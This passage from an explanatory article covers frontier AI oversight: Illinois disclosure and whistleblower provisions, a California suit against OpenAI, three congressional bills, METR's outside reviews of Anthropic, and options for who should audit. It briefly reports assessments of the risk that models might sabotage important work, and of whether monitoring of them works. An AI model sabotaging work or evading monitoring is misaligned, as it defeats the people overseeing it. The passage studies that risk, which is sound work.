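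Illinois also requires large developers to file a yearly disclosure statement before they develop or operate an advanced model there. This is a little like FINRA membership, which a firm needs to deal with the public. But the stated penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, and the state can't bar a developer for unsafe conduct. A large company might fear bad publicity from an audit more than the fine.

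Employees may be a better source of information about problems than auditors, as they have been in cases of corporate fraud. Illinois protects safety staff who report serious dangers or violations to the state. Large developers must also let these staff report problems anonymously inside the company and update them monthly on the investigation.

California also sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. Such cases can end in settlements that impose long supervision, as the FTC's case against Facebook did.

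Three proposals in Congress would let the federal government block dangerous models, a stronger power than the states have. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, much as a new aircraft needs a certificate from the FAA. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies, much like the NRC's resident inspectors. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

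None of the three would override stronger state laws. Illinois already provides for a federal scheme by letting developers comply with certain federal rules instead of its own, if those rules require at least equivalent audits. The accord almost certainly doesn't qualify, because it has no binding requirements.

### What outside reviewers have done so far

Some developers have invited outside reviews without being required to by any of these laws. In October 2025, METR published a review of Anthropic's first report on the risk that its models might sabotage important work. METR agreed that the risk was very low but disagreed with parts of the argument. METR reviewed a written case and relied largely on Anthropic for the facts behind it. An auditor giving reasonable assurance would also have had to test those facts, for example by checking whether the monitoring Anthropic described was working.

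In its later review of the risks from automated research, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about an early warning threshold, so a reviewer that depends on a company for access can still criticize it. Both reviews assessed how dangerous the models were, not whether Anthropic had kept every promise in its framework. Aswad's *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) questions whether Anthropic's wider plans for independent evaluation will create meaningful oversight.

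### Public officials, private auditors or an industry body

Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors working under public oversight. Private firms can hire specialists quickly and pay them well, and a public overseer could punish auditors that become too lenient. The state laws have mostly adopted private auditing and postponed or left out the oversight.

Stein and colleagues, who studied nine auditing systems in other industries, want public bodies to take part directly in the most safety-critical model tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors could review governance and security and run tests that need only ordinary access to a model. This division fits the evidence on secrecy and conflicts of interest, because governments already handle military secrets and don't depend on developers for business. But Stein and colleagues estimate that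 a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff, who would have to come from the same small field.

An industry body could draw on the developers' own experts. Either the accord's regular meetings or the joint testing body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have discussed could grow into one. It could resemble INPO, but FINRA would be the better model if members were reluctant to criticize one another, because FINRA can punish its members and answers to the SEC. So far the accord cannot expel members and no agency can overrule them, and until both change, a company that objects to a finding can leave.

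The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important risks, neglect the harms that affect people most, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". California's law may be an example. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit carried out under an approved standard counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence. That would be fair if the audit was thorough, but a lenient audit would help a careless developer defend itself against the people it had harmed.
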